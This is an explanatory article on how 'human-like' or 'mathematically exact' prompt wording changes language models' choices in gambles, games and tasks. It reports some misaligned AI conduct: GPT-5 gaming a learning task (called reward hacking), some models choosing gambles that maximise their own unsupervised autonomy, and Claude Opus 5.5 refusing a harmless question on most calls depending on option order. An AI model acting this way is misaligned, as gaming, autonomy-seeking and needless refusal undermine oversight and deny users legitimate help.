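# How prompt wording changes a language model's reasoning: asking for human-like or mathematically exact answers

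## What a change of wording can change

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text called the prompt. Developers train it on an enormous body of human writing, and usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Some instructions concern how the model should reason rather than the subject it should reason about. With a human-like instruction, the user asks the model to reason, choose or respond as a person would. With an exactness instruction, the user asks for the rational, calculated or mathematically supported answer. Both are easy to add to a prompt, but their effects are not obvious.

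Suppose a user asks a model twice whether to take 500 dollars for certain or a 50 per cent chance of 1,000 dollars and otherwise nothing. The first prompt ends with "answer as a human would" and the second with "give the mathematically exact answer". The first reply might recommend the 500 dollars because most people would hate to turn it down and leave with nothing. The second might multiply 0.5 by 1,000 to show that the gamble also pays 500 dollars on average, then recommend the certain money because it carries no risk. The second reply looks more mathematical but gives the same advice, and running either prompt again might produce a different reply.

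### From prompt to reply

Another attempt can differ because a model builds its reply out of chance draws. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the software draws one and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole reply *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

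A prompt determines a distribution over replies, and any single reply is one draw from it. The temperature setting controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that even at temperature zero, the way the hardware batches its arithmetic can change the output. They object that most evaluations run each prompt once and treat that one reply as the model's behaviour.

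Suppose, for example, that the model recommends the sure 500 dollars in 95 of 100 replies to the human-like prompt and in 70 of 100 replies to the exactness prompt. Although this is a large effect, a user who tries each prompt once will see the sure money recommended both times in about two cases out of three (0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665), and will reasonably conclude that the wording made no difference.

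The answer also depends on what the model has already written. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) elicited such text by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, and accuracy on arithmetic problems rose sharply in the largest models of the day. To find out why, they tested two variations on Google's LaMDA 137B. The model did about as well as with no reasoning at all when it wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and also when it wrote the reasoning after the answer, so the gain came from writing the steps in words before the answer.

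In those experiments, the reasoning appeared in the ordinary reply because the prompt asked for it there. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards good outputs), to write a long chain of thought before answering, whether or not the user asks for one. This reasoning trace is separate from the final answer. Anthropic's programming guide *Building with extended thinking* describes "thinking" blocks that precede the final response. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* notes that customers pay for reasoning tokens but cannot see them through the company's programming interface. A user who tells such a model to reason like a human may therefore get a human-sounding explanation in the reply while the model reasons as before in a trace the user cannot see.

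An experiment may study only one of these texts, so it helps to check which. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, compared answers with and without an explanation in the reply across fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, with built-in reasoning off. They had to drop that comparison for the newest models from several companies because built-in reasoning can't be switched off in some of them.

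### Form, method and answer

An instruction can change the form of a model's reasoning, its method, or its answer. Form includes tone, stock phrases, layout, language and length. Method is the steps the model takes in its reasoning, such as computing an expected value (the sum of each payoff times its probability) or guessing what other people would do. The answer is what the model finally recommends. Any one of these can change while the other two stay the same.

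The answers "EV = 0.5 × 1,000 = 500; the options tie; choose the certain payment" and "half the time you'd get a grand, half the time nothing, so it averages out at five hundred either way, and I'd just take the cash" share almost no words, but they follow the same steps and give the same advice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) made this kind of edit to chains of thought about moral scenarios. They changed only the markers of certainty, so that one version had "might" and "perhaps" where another had "definitely" and "it is evident that". Among 800 participants, confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error in the reasoning by roughly 40 per cent compared with neutral wording (a coefficient of −0.49 in their logistic regression), while agreement with the verdict and trust in the system barely changed. Wording that sounds more human or more rigorous can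 therefore change how people read the reasoning even when the reasoning itself stays the same.

A change of wording can change a model's method without changing its answer. A model may recommend a sure 500 dollars over a 50% chance of 1,000 dollars because most people would take the sure money, or because the average payoffs are equal and the sure payment carries no risk. These two methods may give different answers if the prize rises to 1,200 dollars. The gamble's average payoff is then 600 dollars, which favours the gamble, but a model guessing what most people would do may well still choose the sure money. A correct answer can also come from faulty reasoning. Wei and colleagues closely read 50 correct LaMDA solutions and found that two had reached the right number by coincidence.

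And the answer can flip while form and method hold still. Two replies can compute the same 500, note the same tie in nearly the same words, and then end on opposite recommendations, since on a tie the calculation permits either. (Whether the written steps reflect what produced the answer, their faithfulness, is a separate problem that no amount of tidy arithmetic on the page can settle.)

### What the two instructions ask for

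Asking a model to answer "like a human" is ambiguous. It can mean asking the model to predict what people would do. Mikaelson and colleagues tested something close to this in nine models. Each model chose between a sure amount of tokens (a play currency) and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, first for itself and then for a human whose preferences it had to estimate. The researchers varied the sure amount to find the point at which the model switched, called its certainty equivalent. A lower certainty equivalent means more caution. Five of the nine models were more cautious when choosing for the human. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent fell from 9.60 tokens to 7.76, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 9.10 to 7.98, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 9.50.

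A user who asks the model to predict what people would do may mean the typical person or the whole range of people. If three quarters of people would take the sure 500 dollars, a model that always takes it matches the typical person but leaves out the quarter who wouldn't. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared 100 agents running on Llama-3.3-70B with 764 people in a foraging task with predators. With no persona in the prompt, the agents fell within the human range but were more cautious, and their risk preferences varied only about half as much as people's.

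A request to answer "like a human" can also mean that the user wants the model to copy human error. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people's willingness to take risks depends on how they see a choice. Someone who prefers a sure gain of 500 dollars to an even chance of gaining 1,000 will often prefer an even chance of losing 1,000 to a sure loss of 500, although the amounts and odds are the same. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) proposes that models learned this bias from the language they were trained on. If so, a model may show the bias without being asked to. The last and most modest reading is that the user only wants a conversational voice, in which case changing the form of the answer is enough.

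A model whose choices become less rational does not necessarily become more human-like. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people, and measured how closely each set of choices matched the human pattern and the choices of an imaginary agent that maximises expected payoff. Human choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the agent's, partly, the researchers suspect, because they had picked gambles on which people depart from it. The leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored between 0.86 and 1 against the agent. Their conversational counterparts scored below 0.5, but no leading model of either kind scored above 0.42 against the human choices.

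Asking for a "mathematically exact" answer leaves the goal unstated, and different goals give different exact answers to the 500-dollar problem. If the goal is to maximise average winnings, the two options tie and there is no single correct answer. If the person has an urgent bill of 1,000 dollars and no other money, only the gamble can pay it. If the person instead has 10,000 dollars in savings and values wealth logarithmically, so that each doubling of wealth is worth as much as the last, the gamble is worth √(10,000 × 11,000) − 10,000, or about 488 dollars, and the sure 500 is better.

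The token experiment included this same tie, when the sure amount was 10 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol's switching point was 9.5 on a ladder of whole tokens, which means it gambled when the sure amount was 9 and took the sure amount at 10. So the model consistently chose the safe option at the tie, even though the gamble had the same expected value.

Models also differ in the goal they use when the prompt doesn't state one. In another of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, an AI system chooses between a guaranteed number of unsupervised decisions per hundred and a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated that the gamble averages 45 and chose it over a guaranteed 34. Claude Opus 5 also calculated 45 but chose a guaranteed 14, reasoning that it shouldn't maximise its own autonomy. In some scenarios, including one about agricultural policy, most of the variation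 across wordings came from a single added sentence stating what to maximise, so the effect of asking for exactness can depend on whether the prompt also states a goal.

Asking for mathematics sometimes seems only to make the answer longer. Ge and colleagues asked models for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one. Most models came closest to the payoff maximiser when asked for one sentence, and asking for mathematics often moved them further away. The researchers guess that a conversational model without training in mathematical reasoning responds to such a request with more words but no better reasoning.

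### Telling an effect from noise

Many models give much the same reply however often a user asks. This is called mode collapse, where a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical responses. Haase and colleagues used repetition as a rough sign of it when they asked twelve models for uses of a plastic bottle. Gemma 3 27B repeated specific phrases in 64 per cent of its outputs, while 99.5 per cent of GPT-5.1's ideas were unique as strings of text.

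Within-prompt spread is how much outputs vary when someone samples the same prompt repeatedly. Between-prompt shift is how much the distribution of outputs changes when the prompt changes. The shift can be large even when the spread is small. For example, a model could take the sure 500 dollars in all 100 replies under one prompt and the gamble in all 100 under another. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a milder version of this in Mikaelson and colleagues' basic token task. Its switching point had a spread of only 0.002 tokens across repeated runs, but moved 1.06 tokens towards caution when the tokens stood for a person's money instead of the model's own play currency.

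*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports separate standard deviations for sampling noise and sensitivity to wording. The first is calculated over ten runs of one prompt with different random seeds, and the second over 30 versions of the prompt (three tones times ten personas) at temperature zero. The relative size of the two effects depends on what one measures. In the plastic-bottle experiment, which had ten prompts and 100 samples for each pairing of model and prompt, the choice of prompt accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in how original the ideas were but only 4 per cent of the variance in how many there were. Repeated sampling of the same prompt accounted for 11 per cent of the variance in originality and 34 per cent of the variance in number.

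It is reasonable to call an instruction's effect meaningful if the instruction changes the method or the answer in the direction the user asked for, and if that change persists when the instruction is paraphrased and is larger than sampling noise.

The direction of a change matters because wording can have large effects that have nothing to do with the request. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the question about unsupervised decisions on 89 per cent of calls when the gamble came first in the prompt and on 1 per cent when the sure option came first, although the order of the options is not an instruction.

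The paraphrase test is there because, as *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) stresses, prompts with the same meaning can yield completely different outputs. An effect that disappears when "answer as a human would" becomes "respond the way a person would" belongs to those particular words. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, offer a simple score for such fragility, which they applied to small alterations of the input: one minus the share of predictions that agree with the commonest one. If eight of ten versions lead to the sure money, the score is 0.2. Mikaelson and colleagues went further and rewrote their prompt in 18 other tones, legalese and film noir among them. They also added irrelevant sentences such as "It is a Tuesday", which show how much a model moves when a prompt gains any sentence at all. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6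 did not move under the great majority of the rewordings. Claude Opus 5 moved by nearly a whole token. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its figures measure spread, so the larger number means less stability.)

Sampling noise depends mostly on the number of replies. If a model takes the sure 500 dollars in seven of ten replies to one prompt and five of ten to another, the gap is 20 percentage points and its standard error is about 21, so chance could easily explain it. With 200 replies to each prompt, the standard error falls to about 5 points, and the same gap becomes hard to attribute to chance. Ge and colleagues drew only ten replies per condition, but they pooled many conditions. They also simulated 1,000 fresh datasets from the observed choice rates and found that chance alone could not account for the split between reasoning and conversational models (p < 0.001).

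## A number game played as a "human" or a "rational" player

In a game, unlike a simple gamble, the payoff depends on what the other player does, so calculating the best move requires guessing how the other player will think. In 2012, the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed the 11–20 money request game, which depends almost entirely on that guess. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels (the Israeli currency) from 11 to 20. Each player receives the amount they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. If Anna asks for 19 and Ben asks for 20, Anna receives 39 shekels and Ben receives 20.

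Asking for 20 guarantees the most money and takes no thought about the opponent. But a player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, a player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player follows instinct, which here means asking for 20, and a level-k player makes the best reply to a player of level k − 1, so each shekel below 20 counts as one more step of thought.

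Arad and Rubinstein's 108 human players made the choices below. The last column gives the game's mathematical solution.

| Request | Level | People | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 5% |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 10% |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 15% |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 20% |
| 16 | 4 | 6% | 25% |
| 15 | 5 | 1% | 25% |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 13% | 0% |

About three quarters of the players asked for 17, 18 or 19, which fits one to three steps of reasoning. The level-k reading is less reliable for requests of 16 or less, because people who made them often said they were guessing. A request of 12, for example, probably doesn't mean that the player thought eight steps ahead.

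### Why the exact answer is a mixture

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In this game, the players can't reach one by both settling on the same number. If both were certain to ask for 17, either could do better by switching to 16. The same undercutting works at every number above 11, and if both ask for 11, either could do better by switching to 20. An equilibrium player therefore has to randomise.

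The probabilities follow from the payoffs. Write pₙ for the chance that the opponent asks for n. A request of n below 20 pays n + 20 × pₙ₊₁ on average, and a request of 20 always pays 20. The highest number in the mixture can never win the bonus, because nobody asks for more, so it pays only its face value. That number must be 20, or the player would do better by asking for 20. A player will randomise only among numbers that pay the same, so every other number in the mixture must also pay 20 on average:

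- 19 + 20 × p₂₀ = 20, so p₂₀ = 0.05
- 18 + 20 × p₁₉ = 20, so p₁₉ = 0.10
- 17 + 20 × p₁₈ = 20, so p₁₈ = 0.15
- 16 + 20 × p₁₇ = 20, so p₁₇ = 0.20
- 15 + 20 × p₁₆ = 20, so p₁₆ = 0.25

These probabilities add up to 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 goes to 15. The mixture includes no lower requests because a request of 14 would pay only 14 + 20 × 0.25 = 19.

A model that answers "17" every time isn't playing the exact solution, however much algebra it writes first. Detecting this takes repeated trials, because 17 is one of the six numbers in the mixture. Two independent requests from an equilibrium player match one time in five, and five in a row are identical about one time in 400.

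The equilibrium is also the right calculation only against an opponent who plays it, and people don't. Against Arad and Rubinstein's players, the best request is 17, which earns an average of 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23 shekels, while 19 earns 20.20. Against a player who always asks for 19, the best request is 18. An instruction to "play rationally" doesn't specify the opponent, just as an instruction to be "mathematically exact" about a gamble doesn't specify the goal. Because 17 is both the best reply to these players and their most common request, a model that asks for 17 might be imitating people or anticipating their choices.

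### Two roles that had nearly the same effect

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) gave the game to eight models between February and April 2024: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet, and two sizes each of Llama 3 and Llama 2. Each model played 1,000 separate sessions with no role in the prompt. All of them except GPT-3.5 tended to ask for 19 or 20. GPT-4 asked for 19 practically every time (mean 19.00, standard deviation 0.00), while GPT-3.5 used the whole range and averaged 15.51.

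To compare the models with people, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions, P and Q, lie from their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(n) ln(P(n)/M(n)) + ½ Σ Q(n) ln(Q(n)/M(n))

Identical distributions score 0 and distributions with no overlap score about 0.69. The researchers then shuffled the human and model answers together 10,000 times to see how large a score chance could produce. All eight models differed from people at p < 0.001. With 1,000 sessions, a test like this will detect even small differences, so the sizes of the differences are more informative, and they were large. Llama 3 8B came closest to people at 0.39, while GPT-3.5 scored 0.42, GPT-4 0.50 and Claude 3 Sonnet 0.56. The same formula, applied to the table above, gives the equilibrium a score of only 0.17, which is closer to the human players than any of the eight models.

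The researchers then kept the rules the same but told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that they were either a human player or a rational player. They collected the models' answers in April and October 2024.

| Model and role | April: average (standard deviation) | October: average (standard deviation) | Divergence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no role | 19.00 (0.00) | 19.00 (0.00) | 0.50 |
| GPT-4, human | 19.00 (0.00) | 19.00 (0.00) | 0.50 |
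| GPT-4, rational | 19.00 (0.00) | 19.00 (0.00) | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5, no role | 15.51 (2.57) | 15.65 (1.66) | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5, human | 15.27 (0.98) | 15.20 (0.65) | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5, rational | 15.26 (0.73) | 15.90 (1.78) | 0.53 |

GPT-4 always asked for 19, whether it was told to play as a "human" or as a "rational" player. Only 12 per cent of people ask for 19, so the "human" label didn't reproduce the spread of human answers. The "rational" label brought GPT-4 no closer to the equilibrium, since always asking for 19 lies 0.53 from it.

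GPT-3.5 did react to the roles in April. Either role lowered its average by about a quarter of a shekel, cut its spread by more than half and moved its answers further from people's. But its averages under the two roles differed by only 0.01 shekels, even though the roles ask for opposite things, so it seems to have responded to having a role and hardly at all to which one it had.

Both roles concentrated GPT-3.5's answers around 15, a number that 1 per cent of people chose and that a player following the equilibrium would choose a quarter of the time. The model probably did not find the equilibrium, though. In the sessions without a role, it justified 16 by saying that the most anyone could win was 36 shekels, and justified 15 by saying that the most was 35. Both claims are wrong, because a player who asks for 19 can win 39.

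Gao and colleagues write in their introduction that instructions to respond rationally and to respond like a human lead to different distributions. Their April figures support this only weakly, and the October figures complicate it. In October the rational player averaged 0.70 more than the human player, but the rational player's own average had risen by 0.64 in six months with no change in the prompt, and its narrow spread had disappeared. Claude 3 Sonnet, with no role at all, went from asking for 20 almost every time to asking for 19 almost every time. The effect of a role measured on one day can be smaller than the change in the same named model between April and October.

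Changing the prompt's language had a larger effect than changing the role. GPT-3.5 averaged 17.51 in Chinese and 18.09 in German, and GPT-4 went from answering 19 to nearly always answering 20 in Chinese. GPT-3.5 was closer to the human players when the prompt was in Chinese (0.38) than when the prompt told it to be human (0.53).

The role figures are the same in the October 2024 and January 2025 preprints. The January abstract opens with studies suggesting that models "exhibit human-like reasoning". *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (Gao, Lee and colleagues, 2025), published that June in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, replaces that phrase with "generate human-like responses". The new wording is safer because readers can infer very little about how a model arrived at its answer from a number between 11 and 20.

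### How deep the reasoning went

On the level-k reading, most of the eight models took no steps or one step where the typical person took three. That would be a neat result if each number reliably marked a number of steps, but the models' explanations suggest other causes. Some of the Claude 3 replies claimed that asking for one shekel *more* than the opponent wins the bonus, and on those rules 20 is an excellent request. Claude 3 Opus also defended 20 as fair to the other player. (A model's stated reason needn't be what produced its choice, so these explanations are only hints.)

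Asking for more reasoning didn't make GPT-4's answers more like people's. They still averaged 19.00 with a prompt to think step by step, a prompt to take a deep breath first, and a prompt stating that the task mattered for the user's career. The same prompts changed some smaller models' answers, but didn't reliably make them more like people's. With the deep-breath prompt, Llama 2 7B mostly chose low numbers that few people choose.

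Two variants of the game test whether a model's choice follows the payoffs. In the "costless" variant, a player who asks for 20 still gets 20, but every other request pays a flat 17 plus any bonus, so asking for an even lower number doesn't reduce the flat payment. This changes the equilibrium a good deal. Each number from 15 to 20 now has a probability of 0.15, and 14 has the remaining 0.10. The "cycle" variant keeps the original payments and adds a bonus for asking for 20 when the other player asks for 11.

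GPT-4 asked for 19 in both the costless and cycle variants. Its consistency happens to match human behaviour in the costless variant, where people's choices didn't change significantly either. In the cycle variant, people chose 19 more often and reasoned less deeply overall. Claude 3 Sonnet also moved towards 19 in that variant, but it had been asking for 20, so the change meant more steps of reasoning.

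Language models look better in an older and more famous game, the number-guessing contest that economists call the beauty contest. Players usually pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player picks about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. The equilibrium is 0, so a model told to be mathematically exact has one number to find, unlike in the money request game. However, 0 is a poor guess against ordinary people. Gao and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 in which language models reasoned about as deeply as people in such contests, or more deeply.

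The researchers suspect that memory helped the models in the beauty contest. When they asked each model 100 times to reproduce the rules of the two games, the models were right 75 to 100 per cent of the time for the beauty contest and almost never for the money request game. This doesn't prove that the models copied their play, since knowing a game's rules is not the same as knowing how to win it. But it does make a good score in the beauty contest weak evidence of a general ability to reason about other players, an ability that did not appear in the money request game.

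### Describing how people reason

A good objection is that "you are a human player" is a bad instruction because it doesn't describe how that player thinks, so the model has to fill that in. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) tried to supply the missing detail by writing prompts for GPT-4o that described different degrees of strategic reasoning, in line with Arad and Rubinstein's theory. They then searched for the mixture of prompts whose combined answers best matched those of the original human players.

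The mixture of prompts is important because a model gives nearly the same number each time it sees a given prompt. Sampling one prompt many times therefore can't reproduce a varied population, but combining several prompts might. Suppose that three prompts reliably produce 19, 18 and 17. If a researcher gives them to 12, 30 and 32 of every 100 agents, respectively, those agents reproduce the choices of about three quarters of the human players, even though each agent's choice is predictable.

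The danger is that a prompt can be made to match any set of data by telling agents which numbers to pick. Manning and Horton give the example of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money. An instruction to offer between 6 and 9 dollars may make an agent match people perfectly when the sum is 20 dollars, but it makes no sense when the sum is 5. The prompt "You are self-interested but fair" could work for both sums.

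They therefore chose their prompts on the original money request game and tested them on its variants. They did the same with three rival sets of prompts, which used historical figures, Myers–Briggs personality types, or bare instructions to select particular numbers. These sometimes matched people's choices in one variant but failed in others. The prompts based on strategic reasoning predicted people's first choices in the variants better than GPT-4o did with no extra instructions.

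The researchers then tested games for which no human data existed. In four new versions with ranges of 1 to 10 or 1 to 7, the level-k prompts cut the prediction error by 53 to 73 per cent compared with plain GPT-4o. The researchers then built a population of 883,320 games, some cooperative and others pure conflict, by varying the range, the bonus and how the game divides money. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people each play one. In the average game, the agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that plain GPT-4o did. The ratio was 1.38 against the equilibrium and 1.48 against the cognitive hierarchy model, a standard theory in which players reason to different depths.

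This is stronger evidence than a close fit to one game. The researchers fixed the agents months before the large set of games existed and preregistered the experiments. Because they sampled the games at random, the result applies to the whole population of games. It also counters some of the pessimism in Gao and colleagues, who had tried several richer prompts without much success. For example, they recruited 143 Americans to play the game and gave the models details such as each person's age, income and religion, but the models' answers became no more varied or human. Describing how a person thinks apparently helps a model much more with this game than describing who the person is.

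Giving the models examples didn't make their reasoning human-like either. Gao and colleagues showed each model three sample answers with reasons, and the models mostly gave answers close to the samples. Claude 3 Opus requested 17.13 on average after seeing high requests and 13.87 after low ones. The researchers compare this to a demand effect, in which participants work out what the experimenter hopes to see and provide it.

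Giving GPT-4 the text of Arad and Rubinstein's article reduced its divergence to 0.13, and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) reduced GPT-4o's to 0.01, too small to distinguish from chance. But the fine-tuning data reproduced the choices of the same 108 people used for the comparison, so GPT-4o had been trained on the answers. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained on a large collection of psychology experiments, scored 0.20 without training on these answers.

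The level-k prompts work, but they require a theory of how people reason in the game and some human data to decide how many agents should get each prompt. Someone who types "answer as a human would" usually has neither, and receives one reply instead of a population of replies. The gains are also relative to a baseline that seems poor from Gao's results, where GPT-4o, like GPT-4, scored 0.50. A method that beats it by half can still leave a lot of human behaviour unpredicted.

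### Newer models as student participants

All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and none of them wrote a long reasoning trace before answering. Evidence from newer models comes from a different kind of task. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 175 people in an alchemy game. Players had to discover the recipes for six potions, each made from two or four ingredients in a fixed order. On each of 144 turns, they chose which potion to attempt, picked the ingredients and saw whether the recipe worked. A surprise test at the end covered all the potions.

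Five models each played 50 times without a persona. Three of them (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B) also played with the persona of a university student who was taking part for course credit and wanted to do their best and "answer honestly, as a typical participant would".

| Average per player | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro: plain, then as student | GPT-5: plain, then as student |
|---|---|---|---|
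| Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.40 | 0.70, 0.77 | 0.87, 0.88 |
| Share of turns repeating the last potion | 0.54 | 0.53, 0.33 | 0.93, 0.95 |
| Variety of potions chosen (entropy, at most 1.79) | 1.67 | 1.51, 1.56 | 0.12, 0.08 |
| Full cycles through all six potions | 1.98 | 1.56, 10.28 | 0, 0 |
| Recipes tested in an orderly sequence | 13.36 | 3.62, 1.38 | 0.54, 0.72 |

The persona hardly changed how GPT-5 played. With or without it, the model found a recipe that worked and kept brewing the same potion. Qwen3 32B was just as steady, repeating its last potion on 94 per cent of turns in both conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour did change by a statistically significant amount, but several of the changes made it less like people. Without a persona, its rates of repeating potions and of cycling through them didn't differ significantly from people's. As a "typical participant", it repeated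 potions far less often than people do and cycled through the full set about five times as often. However, with the persona, its preference for potions in certain positions on the list no longer differed significantly from people's.

This may be partly because the persona requires the model both to do its best and to act like a typical participant, and typical participants succeeded only 40 per cent of the time. Gemini's behaviour as a student also somewhat resembled its behaviour in a separate condition where Molinaro and colleagues asked it to reason step by step. There too it repeated potions less (0.30), cycled more (4.38) and succeeded more often (0.79). Gemini may have responded to the description of a conscientious student as it would to a request for more careful work.

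GPT-5 played steadily under the persona, but the researchers ran it at its lowest reasoning setting, so this doesn't show how it would play after a long reasoning trace. In the runs without a persona, asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't make it play more like a human. It succeeded on 99 per cent of attempts and repeated its last potion on 98 per cent of turns. GPT-5.4, with reasoning set to medium, played on a copy of the website that the human participants had used. It also kept repeating one potion, often one it hadn't managed to make.

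Molinaro and colleagues call GPT-5's strategy a form of reward hacking because it collected successes without learning the rest of the game. But nobody told the players about the final test, and if the aim is to fill as many flasks as possible, it is sensible to keep brewing the one potion you know. People explored anyway, although they got no extra pay or credit for learning the recipes. The persona prompt instructed GPT-5 to behave like those people but didn't mention their curiosity.

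## Telling a model to decide as a rational investor

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) added one sentence at the start of a prompt to tell the model to answer as a rational investor who decides by expected utility. This role was more specific than the "rational player" in the number game, which came with no description of what a rational player does.

Expected utility is the standard economic account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and multiplies it by the outcome's probability. The agent adds up the products for each option and picks the option with the highest total. If utility rises more slowly than money, the agent avoids risk.

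The draft is from January 2026, but the researchers began the work in 2023, and almost all the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024 (the paper dates GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2022). None was a reasoning model. The researchers chose a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and a predecessor from each of four families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Every model answered every question 100 times.

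Six of the sixteen questions concern preferences, meaning what someone wants when the odds and payoffs are known, and the other ten concern beliefs, meaning what someone concludes from evidence. Most are well known from half a century of psychology. One belief question describes a large hospital with about 45 births a day and a small one with about 15, and asks which records more days when over 60 per cent of the babies are boys. The small hospital does, because small samples stray further from the average, but many people expect no difference.

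The researchers classified each answer as rational, human-like, or neither. A rational answer matches expected utility and the laws of probability, while a human-like answer breaks them in the way most people do.

### Two gambles with the same payoffs

The clearest preference question comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory. In the gain version, you receive 1,000 dollars and then choose between an even chance of winning another 1,000 and a sure 500. In the loss version, you receive 2,000 dollars and then choose between an even chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500. Most people take the sure money in the gain version and gamble in the loss version. But the amounts they can end up with are the same:

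- Gain version, sure option: 1,000 + 500 = 1,500
- Gain version, gamble: 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 or 1,000 + 0 = 1,000
- Loss version, sure option: 2,000 − 500 = 1,500
- Loss version, gamble: 2,000 − 0 = 2,000 or 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000

Expected utility looks only at final wealth. For someone who already owns w dollars and has a utility function u, preferring the sure option in the gain version means that

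u(w + 1,500) > ½ u(w + 1,000) + ½ u(w + 2,000)

Preferring the gamble in the loss version implies the reverse, so no utility function can satisfy both. People make the usual pair of choices because they judge each option as a gain or loss relative to the money they were just given.

Someone who cares only about average winnings can pick either option each time without contradiction, since both average 1,500. Bini and colleagues therefore count a pair of choices as rational only if the model takes the sure option both times, as a risk-averse agent would. Gambling both times is also consistent with expected utility theory, for someone who enjoys risk, but they classify it as neither rational nor human-like. So their "rational" score measures risk aversion as well as consistency, but the role sentence mentions only expected utility theory.

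The table below shows how the four large models answered the preference questions when the prompt gave them no role. Each cell lists the percentage of rational answers, then the percentage of human-like ones.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paired gambles | 0, 100 | 0, 100 | 0, 100 | 100, 0 |
| An even chance to win 110 dollars or lose 100 | 100, 0 | 34, 66 | 12, 88 | 100, 0 |
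| A 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 dollars or a sure 5, as a gain and as a loss | 92, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 28, 0 |
| A five-minute drive to save 5 dollars on a cheap or an expensive calculator | 19, 81 | 0, 0 | 0, 100 | 0, 100 |
| A bet on an urn with a known or an unknown mix of balls | 0, 100 | 0, 100 | 0, 100 | 0, 100 |
| 100 dollars now or 110 a day later, today and in a month | 100, 0 | 0, 100 | 0, 100 | 7, 93 |

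Most cells are at 0 or 100, so these models repeated their answers about as much as GPT-4 did in the number game. Their answers also differed widely from each other's. The models did much better on the questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five.

Compared with their predecessors, the large models gave rational answers 23 percentage points less often on questions about preferences and 41 points more often on questions about beliefs. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have taught the newer models human preferences, while more data and computing power may have helped them find the statistically correct answers. The researchers also kept the old questions close to their original wording, so a model may have recalled an answer it had read in training, such as "the small hospital".

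### What one sentence changed

The researchers also tried an opposite role, "a real-world retail investor who makes economic and financial decisions". The table shows how each role changed the answers on average across all twelve models, with standard errors in brackets. The figures are changes in the probability of an answer, so they are in percentage points, although they are marked "%" in the paper.

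| Role and questions | Change in rational answers | Change in human-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rational investor, preferences | +4.3 (1.7) | −4.1 (2.1) |
| Rational investor, beliefs | +3.3 (1.9) | −0.7 (2.4) |
| Retail investor, preferences | −3.9 (1.9) | +1.5 (2.5) |
| Retail investor, beliefs | −0.2 (1.8) | +0.8 (2.0) |

On the preference questions, telling a model to decide as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by about four percentage points, whereas the word "rational" did not move GPT-4's answers in the intended direction in the number game. Bini and colleagues rightly call the four-point increase economically modest. Human-like answers often made up more than half of the total to begin with, so most of the bias remained. Replacing GPT models with Gemini models lowered the rational share by 23 points, over five times as much as the role raised it.

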